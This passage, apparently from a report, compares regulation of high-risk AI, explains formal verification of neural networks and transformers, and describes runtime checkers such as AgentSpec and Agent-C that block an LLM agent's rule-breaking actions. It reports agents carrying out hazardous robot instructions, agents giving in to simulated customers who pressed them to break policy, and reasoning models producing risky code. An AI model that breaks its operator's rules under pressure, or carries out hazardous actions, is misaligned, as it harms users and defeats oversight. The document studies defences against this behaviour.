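The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, matters most to the question of proof because it deals with the meaning of "acceptable". According to the summary in *AI Risk Management*, from the German standards institute DIN, providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the standard "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The draft's contents list, published by DIN, includes a process for setting and updating those criteria. The German public consultation on the draft closed on 11 November 2026, so the text could still change.

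The Act thus leaves the acceptable level of risk to judgement, and the draft standard lets the provider make that judgement. One company could accept a dose error in 1 in 1,000 orders and a competitor in 1 in 10,000, and both could follow the procedure correctly. An authority could check that each company had kept to its own limit, but would find it harder to show that the first company's limit was too high. This arrangement is defensible because the same standard has to cover recruitment software, grid controllers and medical devices, and no single number would suit them all. But it gives the people exposed to the risk little influence over how much of it is acceptable.

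The standard on robustness is less advanced. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as a set of "high-level horizontal requirements" with a method for adapting them to particular fields, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists accuracy as a separate part. Neither summary mentions formal verification or gives a required accuracy level. A provider could still submit a proof as evidence, for example by using the international standard on formal methods for neural networks.

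Providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most of the uses in Annex III, including the grid, so an official might never read any proof a grid company produced. But when a medical device needs an independent assessment, a notified body (an organisation authorised to assess products) examines the evidence before sale.

### Medicine

Medical device manufacturers around the world already use ISO 14971, a standard on risk management. Like the draft European standard, it has the manufacturer set criteria for acceptable risk. In June 2026 the standards organisation ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, which gives guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. According to its summary, the guidance does not cover devices that use large language models or generative AI (ISO, 2026).

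The exclusion doesn't ban such devices, and ISO 14971 still applies to them. The hospital agent's manufacturer would still have to identify hazards and judge the remaining risk, but it couldn't cite the new guidance as the recognised way to do this. It would have to devise a method for open-ended text and persuade an assessor to accept it, whereas a company that uses a small neural network to read X-rays can follow the guidance. Devising a method will probably cost more than following the guidance, and the outcome will probably be less predictable.

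European device law may change again before the AI Act's requirements apply. According to an article on Mondaq, the Commission proposed a revision in December 2025 that would put AI requirements into the device rules and make the device rules the main regime. The hospital agent's manufacturer therefore can't be sure which law will contain its detailed obligations in 2028.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the riskiest devices if there is "reasonable assurance" that they are safe and effective. By statute, the FDA must weigh the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury or illness. This test doesn't depend on the device's technology, and it doesn't require certainty. Most devices that need FDA review go through an easier process, in which the manufacturer shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

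A proof could support an FDA application but would rarely be enough, because proving that a dose stays within a limit doesn't show that patients get better. The FDA normally needs patient data to judge effectiveness, or a comparison with a device that has such data.

Since 2016, US law has also exempted certain programs that give recommendations to health professionals, provided that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. An agent that explains a suggested dose to a doctor might qualify, but one that places the order itself would not. In 2022 Congress allowed manufacturers to get planned changes approved in advance instead of submitting a new application for each one. This is more useful to a developer that retrains its own network according to a plan than to one that depends on another company's language model and doesn't know what the next version will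 be like.

### Nuclear power and what is "reasonably practicable"

Canada's nuclear regulator once required a mathematical comparison of code and specification at Darlington. Its successor took a broader approach in a September 2024 paper on developing AI for nuclear use, published jointly with the British and American regulators. The paper sets out principles rather than requirements, and it doesn't make formal proof a condition of using AI. Under these principles, the care needed depends on the consequences of a failure and the AI's autonomy. The paper also discusses human factors and established safety engineering at length, including how to keep an AI component from disabling other safeguards.

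Regulators might still reject an LLM agent in a shutdown system. A nuclear operator has to justify its whole design to the regulator, and a shutdown component whose failures nobody can predict is hard to justify. An agent that searches maintenance records is much easier to defend because its errors can't directly stop the reactor from shutting down.

British regulators, including the nuclear one, also apply a general duty that can require proof in some cases and not in others. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers must protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Following a 1949 case about a miner killed by a collapsing tunnel, the courts interpret this to mean that an employer must take a precaution unless the money, time or trouble required would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

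Suppose an untested dose program has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of letting a fatal overdose through, and the hospital will use it for ten years. A proof that removes this risk prevents 0.01 deaths on average. UK officials value each death prevented at roughly £2 million, so the benefit is £20,000. The proof might take an engineer a day, so the hospital would have little excuse for omitting it unless something else, such as thorough testing, had already reduced the risk. Now suppose a proof about the language model itself were possible, cost £50 million and prevented 0.1 deaths. The cost would be 250 times the benefit, and courts would be unlikely to require it.

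The duty therefore favours proof where proof is easy to produce, and it can become stricter as tools improve. If AI systems make it much easier to prove ordinary code correct, a company that could once call verification impracticable may lose that defence. In a prosecution, the burden is on the employer to show that doing more was not reasonably practicable, which is nearly the reverse of the EU's presumption of conformity. The Act also covers patients. In 2014 a court fined the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust under it after a diabetic patient died because staff had not given her insulin.

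Unlike the EU's AI Act, the British system has general numerical guidelines. The Health and Safety Executive normally treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for members of the public, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. These figures give a sense of scale, although they were not designed for medical treatment, where patients accept some risk in return for a benefit. A patient who receives 50 orders a year would reach the upper limit if 1 order in 500,000 were fatal. Testing alone would need about 1.5 million runs without a fatal error to show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower, but a hospital could also take into account the pharmacist and the dose program, which stop some of the agent's errors before they reach the patient.

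### Guidance written for agents

Singapore's government published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit in advance which tools and data an agent can use, and to choose points at which a person must approve its actions. In a hospital, that could mean letting the agent reorder a regular medicine but requiring a person to sign for the first dose of an opioid. The framework recommends testing but doesn't set a maximum failure rate.

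In the United States, NIST's general risk framework is also voluntary. Levy and Perl describe its four functions as govern, map, measure and manage, which form a process but set no threshold that a system must meet. They also review China's rules, which are binding. Providers of some AI services must register their algorithms or undergo security assessments, mainly because the service could influence public opinion, not because it could injure someone. An LLM agent that ran a chemical plant without publishing anything might face less scrutiny under these rules than a chatbot, although industrial safety law would still apply to the plant.

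### Where each regime stands on proof

| Regime | Proof | Number | Process | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Not required | Provider sets thresholds and declares accuracy | Risk management for the system's whole life | Required |
| US medical device law | Not required | No general failure rate | FDA review of safety and effectiveness for many devices | Can exempt software that only advises professionals |
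| UK health and safety law | Only where reasonably practicable | Guidelines on annual risk of death | Risk assessment | No general rule for AI |
| Joint nuclear paper | Not required | None | Principles scaled to consequences and autonomy | Strong emphasis |
| Singapore's agent framework | Not required | None | Voluntary limits, testing and monitoring | Approval at chosen points |
| NIST's risk framework | Not required | None | Voluntary | Recommended |

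Older standards for conventional technology, such as the top levels of IEC 61508 and the Common Criteria, have the clearest preference for proof. AI regulations mostly rely on process and human oversight. British law is the most likely to make a proof compulsory in practice, but only for components simple enough to prove at a reasonable cost.

Leaving language models out of rules or guidance can either reduce a developer's duties or make them harder to meet. When the EU leaves a grid-forecasting agent out of its high-risk category, the developer avoids a set of duties and can sell the agent with fewer checks. ISO's guidance on medical devices also leaves out language models, but there the developer keeps the same duties and loses a recognised way to meet them. Early aviation guidance similarly gave manufacturers no accepted way to get a language model approved.

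In the second situation, a developer may find a proof useful even though nobody has asked for it. A notified body that examines the hospital agent has no ISO guidance for judging how the language model handles free text, but it can check a proof about three lines of ordinary code. The developer could argue that the program blocks the worst dosing errors as long as the recorded weight is right, and focus its tests on the remaining hazards, such as a missed allergy or the wrong drug at a permitted dose.

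## Proving properties of a neural network

The proof of the hospital's dose program follows three lines of code, but a language model has no such lines. Bollig explains in *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) that a trained network still carries out a precise sequence of instructions, so methods for proving properties of programs can in principle apply to it.

The usual question is whether the network's output lies in a set Y for every input in a set X. Suppose the hospital trains a small network to suggest a dose per kilogram from a patient's weight, age and kidney function. X could contain every weight from 3 to 150 kg, combined with every age and kidney reading, and Y could contain every dose up to 15 mg per kilogram. A verifier then returns a proof that the network always stays within the limit, a patient for whom it doesn't, or "unknown". Weight can take any value in its range, so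 testing could not cover every possible patient.

### Bounds and splits

The simplest networks consist of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum z through a fixed function. This function is often ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A network of ReLU units computes a function made entirely of straight-line pieces. Proving properties of the network is difficult because it requires working out which pieces apply to which inputs.

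Take a network with one input, two ReLU units and one output:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2

The property to prove is y ≤ 1. The quickest method, interval arithmetic, tracks only the lowest and highest value at each step. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting these ranges shows only that y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2, which is not enough to prove that y ≤ 1.

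The network never outputs 2. That would require x = 2 in the first unit and x ≤ 1 in the second, but both units receive the same x, which interval arithmetic doesn't take into account. Cutting the range into smaller pieces reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. On a piece from a to a + w, with a at least 1, the upper bound is (a + w) − (a − 1) = 1 + w, which is above 1 however small w is.

The proof works if the verifier splits the range at x = 1, where the second unit switches on, and keeps the formulas instead of only their ranges:

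- If x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1.
- If x is between 1 and 2, ReLU(x − 1) = x − 1, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

Other methods keep part of the connection without splitting. A zonotope describes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) presents it as an efficient improvement on intervals. Here x = 1 + e, where e is between −1 and 1. The first unit outputs 1 + e. The second receives e, and its output always lies between e/2 and e/2 + 1/2. Subtracting gives y between 1/2 + e/2 and 1 + e/2, so y is between 0 and 1.5. This range is narrower than −1 to 2 but still not enough.

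A different straight line would have made the split unnecessary. ReLU(e) is never less than e, so y is at most (1 + e) − e = 1. Leading verifiers therefore search for good slopes as well as good places to split. In a large network, even the best choice of lines may not be enough without splitting.

The procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier translates the network into equations, calculates bounds for every unit, and stops if the bounds on the output prove the property. If they don't, it looks for a counterexample. If it finds none, it picks a unit whose input could be either positive or negative, splits the problem into those two cases, and recalculates the bounds for each. With unlimited time, repeating these steps settles any question about a ReLU network with linear limits on its inputs and outputs, so the method is complete as well as sound.

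Verification can take too long because each undecided unit can double the number of cases. The small network had one undecided unit and needed two cases. Twenty undecided units can produce about a million cases, and 300 can produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers usually check far fewer, because they drop a case as soon as its bounds prove the property, and fixing one unit often decides others. The number of cases they must check depends on how tight the bounds are.

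### The collision-avoidance proofs

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier that extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, to ReLU units. They tested it on networks for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. Reluplex proves statements about the networks themselves, whereas the safety-net design makes such networks safe by storing their errors in a list.

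The 45 networks have 300 units each. Five inputs describe the encounter, five outputs score the possible instructions, and the lowest score determines which instruction is given. One property requires that "clear of conflict" never have the lowest score when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A proof covers every position and speed in the stated range, including those between the points of a table. But it rules out only that one bad answer, so the network could still select a poor turn.

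*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the ten original properties, which make 186 separate problems when four of them are applied to all 45 networks. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each problem.

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Roughly, a computer can quickly confirm a violation given the right pattern of active and inactive units, but every known algorithm for finding such a pattern takes exponential time on the hardest cases.

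Verifying ReLU networks is hard because they can encode logic puzzles. Let a, b and c each be 0 or 1, and consider the condition "a or b or not c". The unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. A network that adds up one such unit per condition can output 0 only if some choice of values satisfies every condition. Deciding whether such a choice exists is an NP-complete problem, and a verifier that always answered quickly would solve it quickly. Real verification problems also allow values between 0 and 1, so the full construction needs extra units to rule those out. VNN-COMP uses 100 networks of this kind to test verifiers for bugs, since the networks' designers know the right answers in advance.

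### What verifiers could do in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for verification tools. The organisers run each tool on cloud computers of equal cost, with a time limit for every problem. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing for an unanswered problem, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each set of problems scores 100. In 2026 the main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets, so the maximum score was 2,400.

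| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The winner settled 94% of the problems. It had also won in 2025, when only seven tools were ranked (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, was a new tool that two people at Stony Brook University created in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, looks for a counterexample and then tries to prove the property using bounds without splitting. It settled 46% of the problems, but found far more counterexamples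 than proofs.

The 94% doesn't predict how a verifier would do on an arbitrary network, because researchers proposed the problems with current tools in mind and removed some that were too easy. The wrong answers also matter, because a verifier is itself a program and can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a regulator who receives a "proved" result has to trust the tool that produced it.

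The networks in the competition vary widely in size:

| Problem set | Task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | classify sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | avoid collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | classify small images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| cGAN | generate images of a road and estimate distance | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
| TLL Verify Bench | compute artificial test functions | 17,000–67 million | 2 |
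| VGGNet16 | classify photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The difficulty of verification depends at least as much on the input set and the property as on the size of the network. The last row therefore doesn't show that verification works in general for networks with 138 million parameters, or that language models differ only in being larger. The VGGNet16 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing every pixel slightly. Another set, MetaRoom, has networks with up to 7.4 million parameters, but its camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre. A narrow input range leaves few units undecided, so even a huge network can behave almost like a single linear formula within that range.

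A property can also be harder to prove for one network than for another that computes the same function. The competition's Relusplitter problem set contains existing networks rewritten without changing their outputs. Units that were always on or always off become undecided, which makes the property harder to prove.

Training also affects how easily a network's properties can be proved. One group of image classifiers in the competition had special training to make proofs easier. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14% of the images for a wide network trained to withstand changes of 2/255 in each pixel value, but on only 1.3% for a wide network trained for changes four times as large. The second network was less accurate, classifying 58% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 85% for the first.

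The problem set closest to the hospital agent is safeNLP, which includes data about harmful medical advice from chatbots. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network then sorts the lists into two classes. The researchers rephrase a sentence in many ways, draw the smallest box around the resulting points, and use the verifier to try to prove that the small network assigns every point in the box to the same class. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers. It also doesn't apply to a doctor's sentence if the resulting point falls outside the box.

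### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Most verification algorithms model a network's arithmetic with real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits and round after each operation. A property that is true of the mathematical network can therefore be false of the network running on a computer.

Consider y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.1), with the property y ≤ 0.1. The earlier argument proves this for every x. But on an ordinary computer with 64-bit numbers, x = 2 gives 2 − 1.9 = 0.10000000000000009, which is more than 0.1. A patient would not notice an error this small in a dose. But in a classifier, an equally small error can change the answer when two scores are nearly tied, and rounding errors can grow over many layers.

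This caused a practical problem for VNN-COMP. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it missed the specification by no more than a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample to it. From 2026, the input of a counterexample must meet the specification exactly. If the output misses the required value by less than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't treat the result as evidence that a competing proof is wrong. They also fixed the software version and the type of processor for the check, which makes the results repeatable but can't establish what the "true" output is.

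The two main remedies are to include rounding errors in the verifier's bounds, as PyRAT does on ordinary processors, or to prove a stricter limit than the one required. For a dose limit of 300 mg, proving that the network never exceeds 299 mg would leave an ample margin. *Spec2Weights* (2026) describes a certificate for small networks that specifies the inputs and arithmetic it covers. A hosted language model is harder to cover this way because its rounding varies with server load.

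### Transformers and the limits of any verifier

Language models use the transformer architecture, in which a mechanism called attention updates each word's representation with a weighted average of information from other words. These weights depend on the text, whereas the weights in a ReLU layer are fixed. The verifier has to multiply one uncertain quantity by another, so its bounds widen quickly.

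A verifier can recover some of the lost precision by using the fact that attention weights always add up to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three words, where the first weight lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the second between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third between 0.2 and 0.4. From these ranges alone, the first two weights could both be 0.5, so the verifier can't prove that the first word gets the most attention. But the lower limits already add up to 1, so every weight must equal its lower limit, and the first weight is 0.2 higher than the second.

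Theorists have asked whether any algorithm could settle every question about a transformer. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study encoders, transformers that take a text as input and output "accept" or "reject". They ask whether any text makes a given encoder output "accept". If "accept" means that a text triggers forbidden behaviour, proving safety means showing that no such text exists.

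| Setting | Can an algorithm always decide? |
|---|---|
| Idealised encoders, texts of any length | No |
| The same, with precision that grows slowly with the length of the text | No |
| Numbers with a fixed count of bits, texts of any length | Yes, but the problem is NEXPTIME-hard |
| Texts up to a given length | Yes, but the problem is NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete |

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every instance of it correctly, however long it runs. Sälzer and colleagues prove that a question about idealised encoders is undecidable by translating a known undecidable puzzle about laying tiles into it. They also prove that a fixed number of bits makes the question decidable but still NEXPTIME-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm for it can exist. With a length limit, the difficulty depends on how the limit is written. A limit of a million takes only seven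 digits, so the work can be exponential in the length of a very short question, and the problem is NEXPTIME-complete. If the limit is written as a million tally marks, the question is much longer, and the problem is only NP-complete relative to that length.

Idealised encoders, unlike real ones, have unlimited precision and an attention rule that picks only the highest-scoring words. According to *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), the question is also undecidable for two-layer transformers with softmax, the attention rule that real models use, if they have no information about word positions and texts can be of any length. The same paper proves that, even with limited text length and finite arithmetic, deciding whether a two-layer transformer never produces a given output is co-NP-complete. Certifying that no text causes a leak is therefore hard, although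 a text that does cause one is easy to check once somebody has found it.

Verification in general becomes harder when a model can write out intermediate steps. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, prove that such transformers can carry out any computation that a computer can, given unlimited steps. No verifier can answer every question about them, because it would then also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. A different architecture does not necessarily help. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, find the same pattern for state space models, one of the transformer's main rivals. The problem is undecidable in general, and decidable but hard once text length or arithmetic precision is limited.

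### What the theorems leave open

These results don't rule out proving a language model safe. A real model has a limited context and stores its numbers in a fixed number of bits, so in principle a computer could test it on every possible text. In practice there are far too many, just as there are too many possible notes for a safety net. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) that a verifier that can only send texts to the model and read its answers may have to try them all.

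A verifier that can read the weights may be able to rule out many texts at once. The undecidability theorems exclude an automatic method that is sound and always reaches an answer, but they allow a sound, incomplete verifier that sometimes returns "unknown". A hospital could use such a verifier if it resolved the few questions the hospital cares about.

Hardness results also describe the worst case. Although verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the competition's problems. Developers can make verification easier by training the network for tight bounds or restricting its inputs. Agarwal and colleagues recommend sets of texts whose structure a verifier can exploit, such as those that follow a fixed grammar. If the hospital replaced free-text notes with a form of 20 fields, each with a few permitted values, there would be far fewer possible inputs and their structure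 would be known. But the hospital wants a language model mainly because it can read free text.

Practical verification has progressed more slowly for transformers than for simpler networks. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) describes transformers as largely out of reach of the tools developed for other networks. The two vision transformers in VNN-COMP have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification feasible.

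### Results on actual language models

Zhang and colleagues applied their method to GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to check whether its choice of next token stays the same when the numbers representing the input change slightly. The changes they allowed were only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certified region around a sentence doesn't contain any other sentence. The hospital's notes differ by whole words, so such a certificate would cover only the note already tested.

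Even this isn't a full proof, because one error term in the calculation for the whole model is estimated from samples and then doubled for safety. The doubled estimate could still be too low, although Zhang and colleagues searched for counterexamples and found none.

Proving properties that hold under real changes of wording is much harder. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tested small text classifiers against attackers who replace words with synonyms. One classifier was built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, and trained in the ordinary way. The bounds certified none of its documents, but it still had about 50% accuracy under the strongest attacks. The share of documents it classifies correctly despite any permitted swap is therefore between 0% and about 50%. Training for tight bounds helped, but two classifiers of another type then gave the same answer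 to every document, which made them immune to word swaps but useless.

Sometimes a proof fails because the property is false. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced a single word with a synonym and found that GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases. Even a better verifier could not prove that the prediction stays the same in those cases. Some of the changes may be harmless, since a different next word can lead to an equally good sentence, but a verifier that compares tokens cannot distinguish them from harmful ones.

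Ladner and Althoff mainly study the simpler networks that researchers use to interpret a language model. Each one imitates part of a layer, and its active features have readable labels. In one example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activates features about pathogens, but after a small rewording the main features concern workplace culture. An auditor who relied on the labels would let the request through. The verifier can prove a limit on how far the imitation differs from the original layer, and special training reduced this limit by about 90% for one GPT-2 layer. But of the 20 most active features for a sentence, only two or three provably stayed among the top 20 when the wording changed.

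These proofs cover one layer at a time. Joining them into a proof about the whole model would require showing that every possible output of one layer falls within the input set used for the next. In the retrained GPT-2 example, that input set was about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff think better verifiers and retrained models could close this gap, but they call verification of the full model a vision for future work.

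Another approach is to replace part of the model with something whose properties are easier to prove. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaced a mechanism that completes quotation marks, in a model the size of GPT-2, with a short symbolic program and verified the result on 1,280 fixed prompts. The paper states that this doesn't verify the original GPT-2.

Researchers have calculated guaranteed bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as VGGNet16. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this by fixing the prompt and examining the possible responses. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the responses form a tree. BEAVER explores the most likely branches first and checks each finished response against a rule. Suppose the hospital agent's answer is "300 mg" with probability 0.90, "250 mg" with 0.05 and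 "3,000 mg" with 0.02, and the remaining 0.03 is unexplored. If only the third answer breaks the dose rule, the probability of a compliant answer is between 0.95 and 0.98.

The bounds are certain for that prompt, whereas a sampling-based estimate of robustness always has some chance of being wrong. On 300 prompts that invited insecure code, BEAVER certified Llama-3.3-70B as safe on 25 and risky on 155, and left 120 undecided. It took about two minutes per prompt. BEAVER also checked whether two reasoning models' answers matched their reasoning. Among reasoning chains that contained acceptable code, 22% for one model and 49% for the other still led to a risky answer.

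"Safe" in these tests means that at least 90% of the probability goes to acceptable responses, so the model may break the rule up to one time in ten. Proving a limit of 1 in 10,000 would require exploring much more of the tree. BEAVER also stopped responses at 32 tokens for code, far shorter than an agent's whole run. The hospital could use BEAVER to examine a few critical prompts in detail, but each new patient note creates a new prompt that requires its own calculation.

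### Properties that nobody can write down

Faster verifiers would still need a mathematically defined property to verify. In Bollig's example, proving that an image classifier recognises dogs correctly would first require a definition of which pictures show a dog, and anyone who could write one probably wouldn't need the network.

Researchers often prove that a network is robust to small changes in its input. This property can be stated exactly, but it doesn't imply that the output is right. A classifier that mistakes a wolf for a dog may make the same mistake after a few pixels change, and so count as robust. For text, even a "small change" is hard to define. Replacing a word with a dictionary synonym can alter the meaning of a sentence, since a synonym for "culture" in an office may not fit "culture" in a laboratory. When the meaning changes, the model ought to change its answer.

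The same difficulty affects attempts to prove that a model never follows a harmful instruction. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so they use programs to check each response. One program checks whether a response contains any of 3,294 email addresses, which is an exact rule. For toxicity they use another neural network, and a response fails if its score reaches 0.5. BEAVER's bounds therefore describe which responses the second network scores as toxic. If that network gives a politely phrased insult a score below 0.5, the bounds include the same mistake.

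The hospital's dose limit is closer to the list of email addresses, because it compares numbers. A rule against harmful instructions in referral letters is closer to toxicity, and arguably harder. "Stop the blood thinner three days before the operation" is a normal request from a surgeon, but it could kill a patient who has no operation planned. Whether the agent should follow it depends on who wrote the letter and on the operating schedule, but a formula that uses only the words of the letter must give the same answer regardless of both.

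## Enforcing formal rules on an agent's actions

In runtime enforcement, software outside the language model checks each proposed action against fixed rules before the agent takes it. A proof therefore only has to cover the actions the software allows, not the model itself.

### What the checker guarantees

Suppose the hospital agent's model proposes an order of 300 mg for the child in bed 12. Normally the scaffolding would place the order at once. With enforcement, it first passes the order to a checker, an ordinary program that looks up the child's weight and allergies and evaluates the rule. The checker can then do one of three things:

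- **Allow:** the scaffolding sends exactly that order.
- **Block:** nothing goes to the pharmacy, and the model usually gets a message so that it can try something else.
- **Refer:** a pharmacist decides, for instance because the drug has no entry in the dose table.

Let *a* be an order, *s* the true facts about the patient when the order goes out, and *ŝ* the facts the checker reads. Write φ(*a*, *s*) for "order *a* obeys the rule, given facts *s*". The guarantee needs three conditions:

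1. Every order the pharmacy receives has passed the checker, and nothing alters it afterwards.
2. The checker is correct, so if it allows *a*, then φ(*a*, *ŝ*) is true.
3. The data are true, so *ŝ* and *s* agree on every fact the rule uses.

If an order reaches the pharmacy, the checker has allowed it, so φ(*a*, *ŝ*) is true. Because the data are true, φ(*a*, *s*) is also true. This argument doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker takes complete control of the model. The guarantee doesn't cover orders that a pharmacist approves after a referral.

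A proof about code can establish only the second condition. The first depends on how the hospital connects its computers, and the third depends on the hospital's records.

### AgentSpec: triggers, conditions and responses

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language in which each rule names an event, a condition and a response. The dose rule might look like this:

```
rule @dose_limit
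trigger place_order
check over_limit
enforce stop
end
```

A programmer has to write `over_limit` separately, as a function that compares the dose with the limit. Instead of stopping the agent, a rule can require human input, run a fixed action or prompt the model to re-examine its plan. The last option returns the decision to the language model, so it provides no guarantee.

Wang and colleagues tested the rules on a benchmark of 750 requests to run risky code. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). The paper gives a detection rate of over 90%, which fits these figures if one excludes 58 programs that lacked the requested flaw. Most of the remaining misses involved side-channel weaknesses, where the rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs. Human inspectors released 58 of the 333 flagged programs as harmless.

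In a second test, an agent controlled a robot arm. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of hazardous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop, depending on the category of hazard. Adding rules reduced this to zero in every category, but also lowered the agent's success on safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which allows pouring only onto objects listed as safe to get wet, covered 96 hazardous scenarios. It also prevents the agent from pouring onto harmless objects missing from the list.

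Evaluating a rule's conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the agents needed 10 to 25 seconds per task. The delay is much longer if the rule requires asking a person.

Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks. The results are good evidence that the language can express rules against known dangers, but a hospital would have to identify the dangers itself.

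### Agent-C: rules about sequence

The dose rule applies to a single order. Other rules concern what the agent did earlier, such as a requirement to look up a patient's allergies before ordering a drug. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* presents Agent-C, a system for enforcing such rules. In logical form, the allergy rule is:

for every order(p, drug) at step t, there is a step t′ < t with lookup_allergies(p)

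The patient p must be the same in both places, so looking up another patient's allergies doesn't count. Rules can also use the tools' data, such as the total dose already ordered that day, so the checker can stop the agent from placing the same permitted order five times.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of the run and uses a logic solver, Z3, to check whether any continuation of the run could satisfy all the rules. If the solver doesn't find one, Agent-C discards the call. If the model's weights are open, Agent-C can back up to the start of the faulty call and generate it again. Commercial models don't give enough access for this, so Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt. In a test with a small open model, backing up reduced the amount of generated text by between 40% and 54%.

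Because the solver checks whether the agent can still meet a rule, Agent-C can prevent violations of rules about what must happen before an action, but may only report violations of rules about what must happen after it. Suppose a blood test must follow every order for a certain antibiotic. When the agent orders the drug, it can still order the test, so Agent-C allows the order. If the agent then tries to finish without ordering the test, Agent-C ends the run with an error, but the pharmacy already has the drug order. The proof that a whole run complies doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to runs that end normally.

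Agent-C's developers tested it on simulated customer service, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The policies included confirming a customer's identity before looking up an order. These are the retail results:

| Model | Protection | Runs that kept the rules | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard, a language model as judge | 77.1% | 9.6% |
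| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% |

In 17 further retail tasks, the simulated customer tried to get the agent to break the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in 29% of them without protection and in none with Agent-C. Newer models probably break fewer rules on their own. Agent-C's developers made the comparison with AgentSpec and wrote the rules for both systems. On the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec completed slightly more than Agent-C (38.7% against 35.8%).

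The theorem predicts a score of 100% if the software works, so the last column is more informative. But part of the improvement in that column comes from the metric's definition, since an unprotected agent gets no credit for a task it completes by breaking a rule. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) gives a better reason to expect a real gain. On a benchmark that scores the final state of a database, simple checks on the agent's calls raised task success by blocking wrong entries that would have made the task impossible to complete.

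Agent-C was slower, taking an average of 480 seconds per task with Qwen3-32B, compared with 409 for AgentSpec and 333 without protection. The extra two and a half minutes over an unprotected agent hardly matter for a repeat prescription but could matter in an emergency.

Agent-C also assumes that no other process changes the tools' data. That is false in a hospital, where a nurse may record a new allergy after the checker has read the list but before the order goes out. The hospital could close this gap by making the check and the order a single database transaction.

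### VeriGuard: policy code proved in advance

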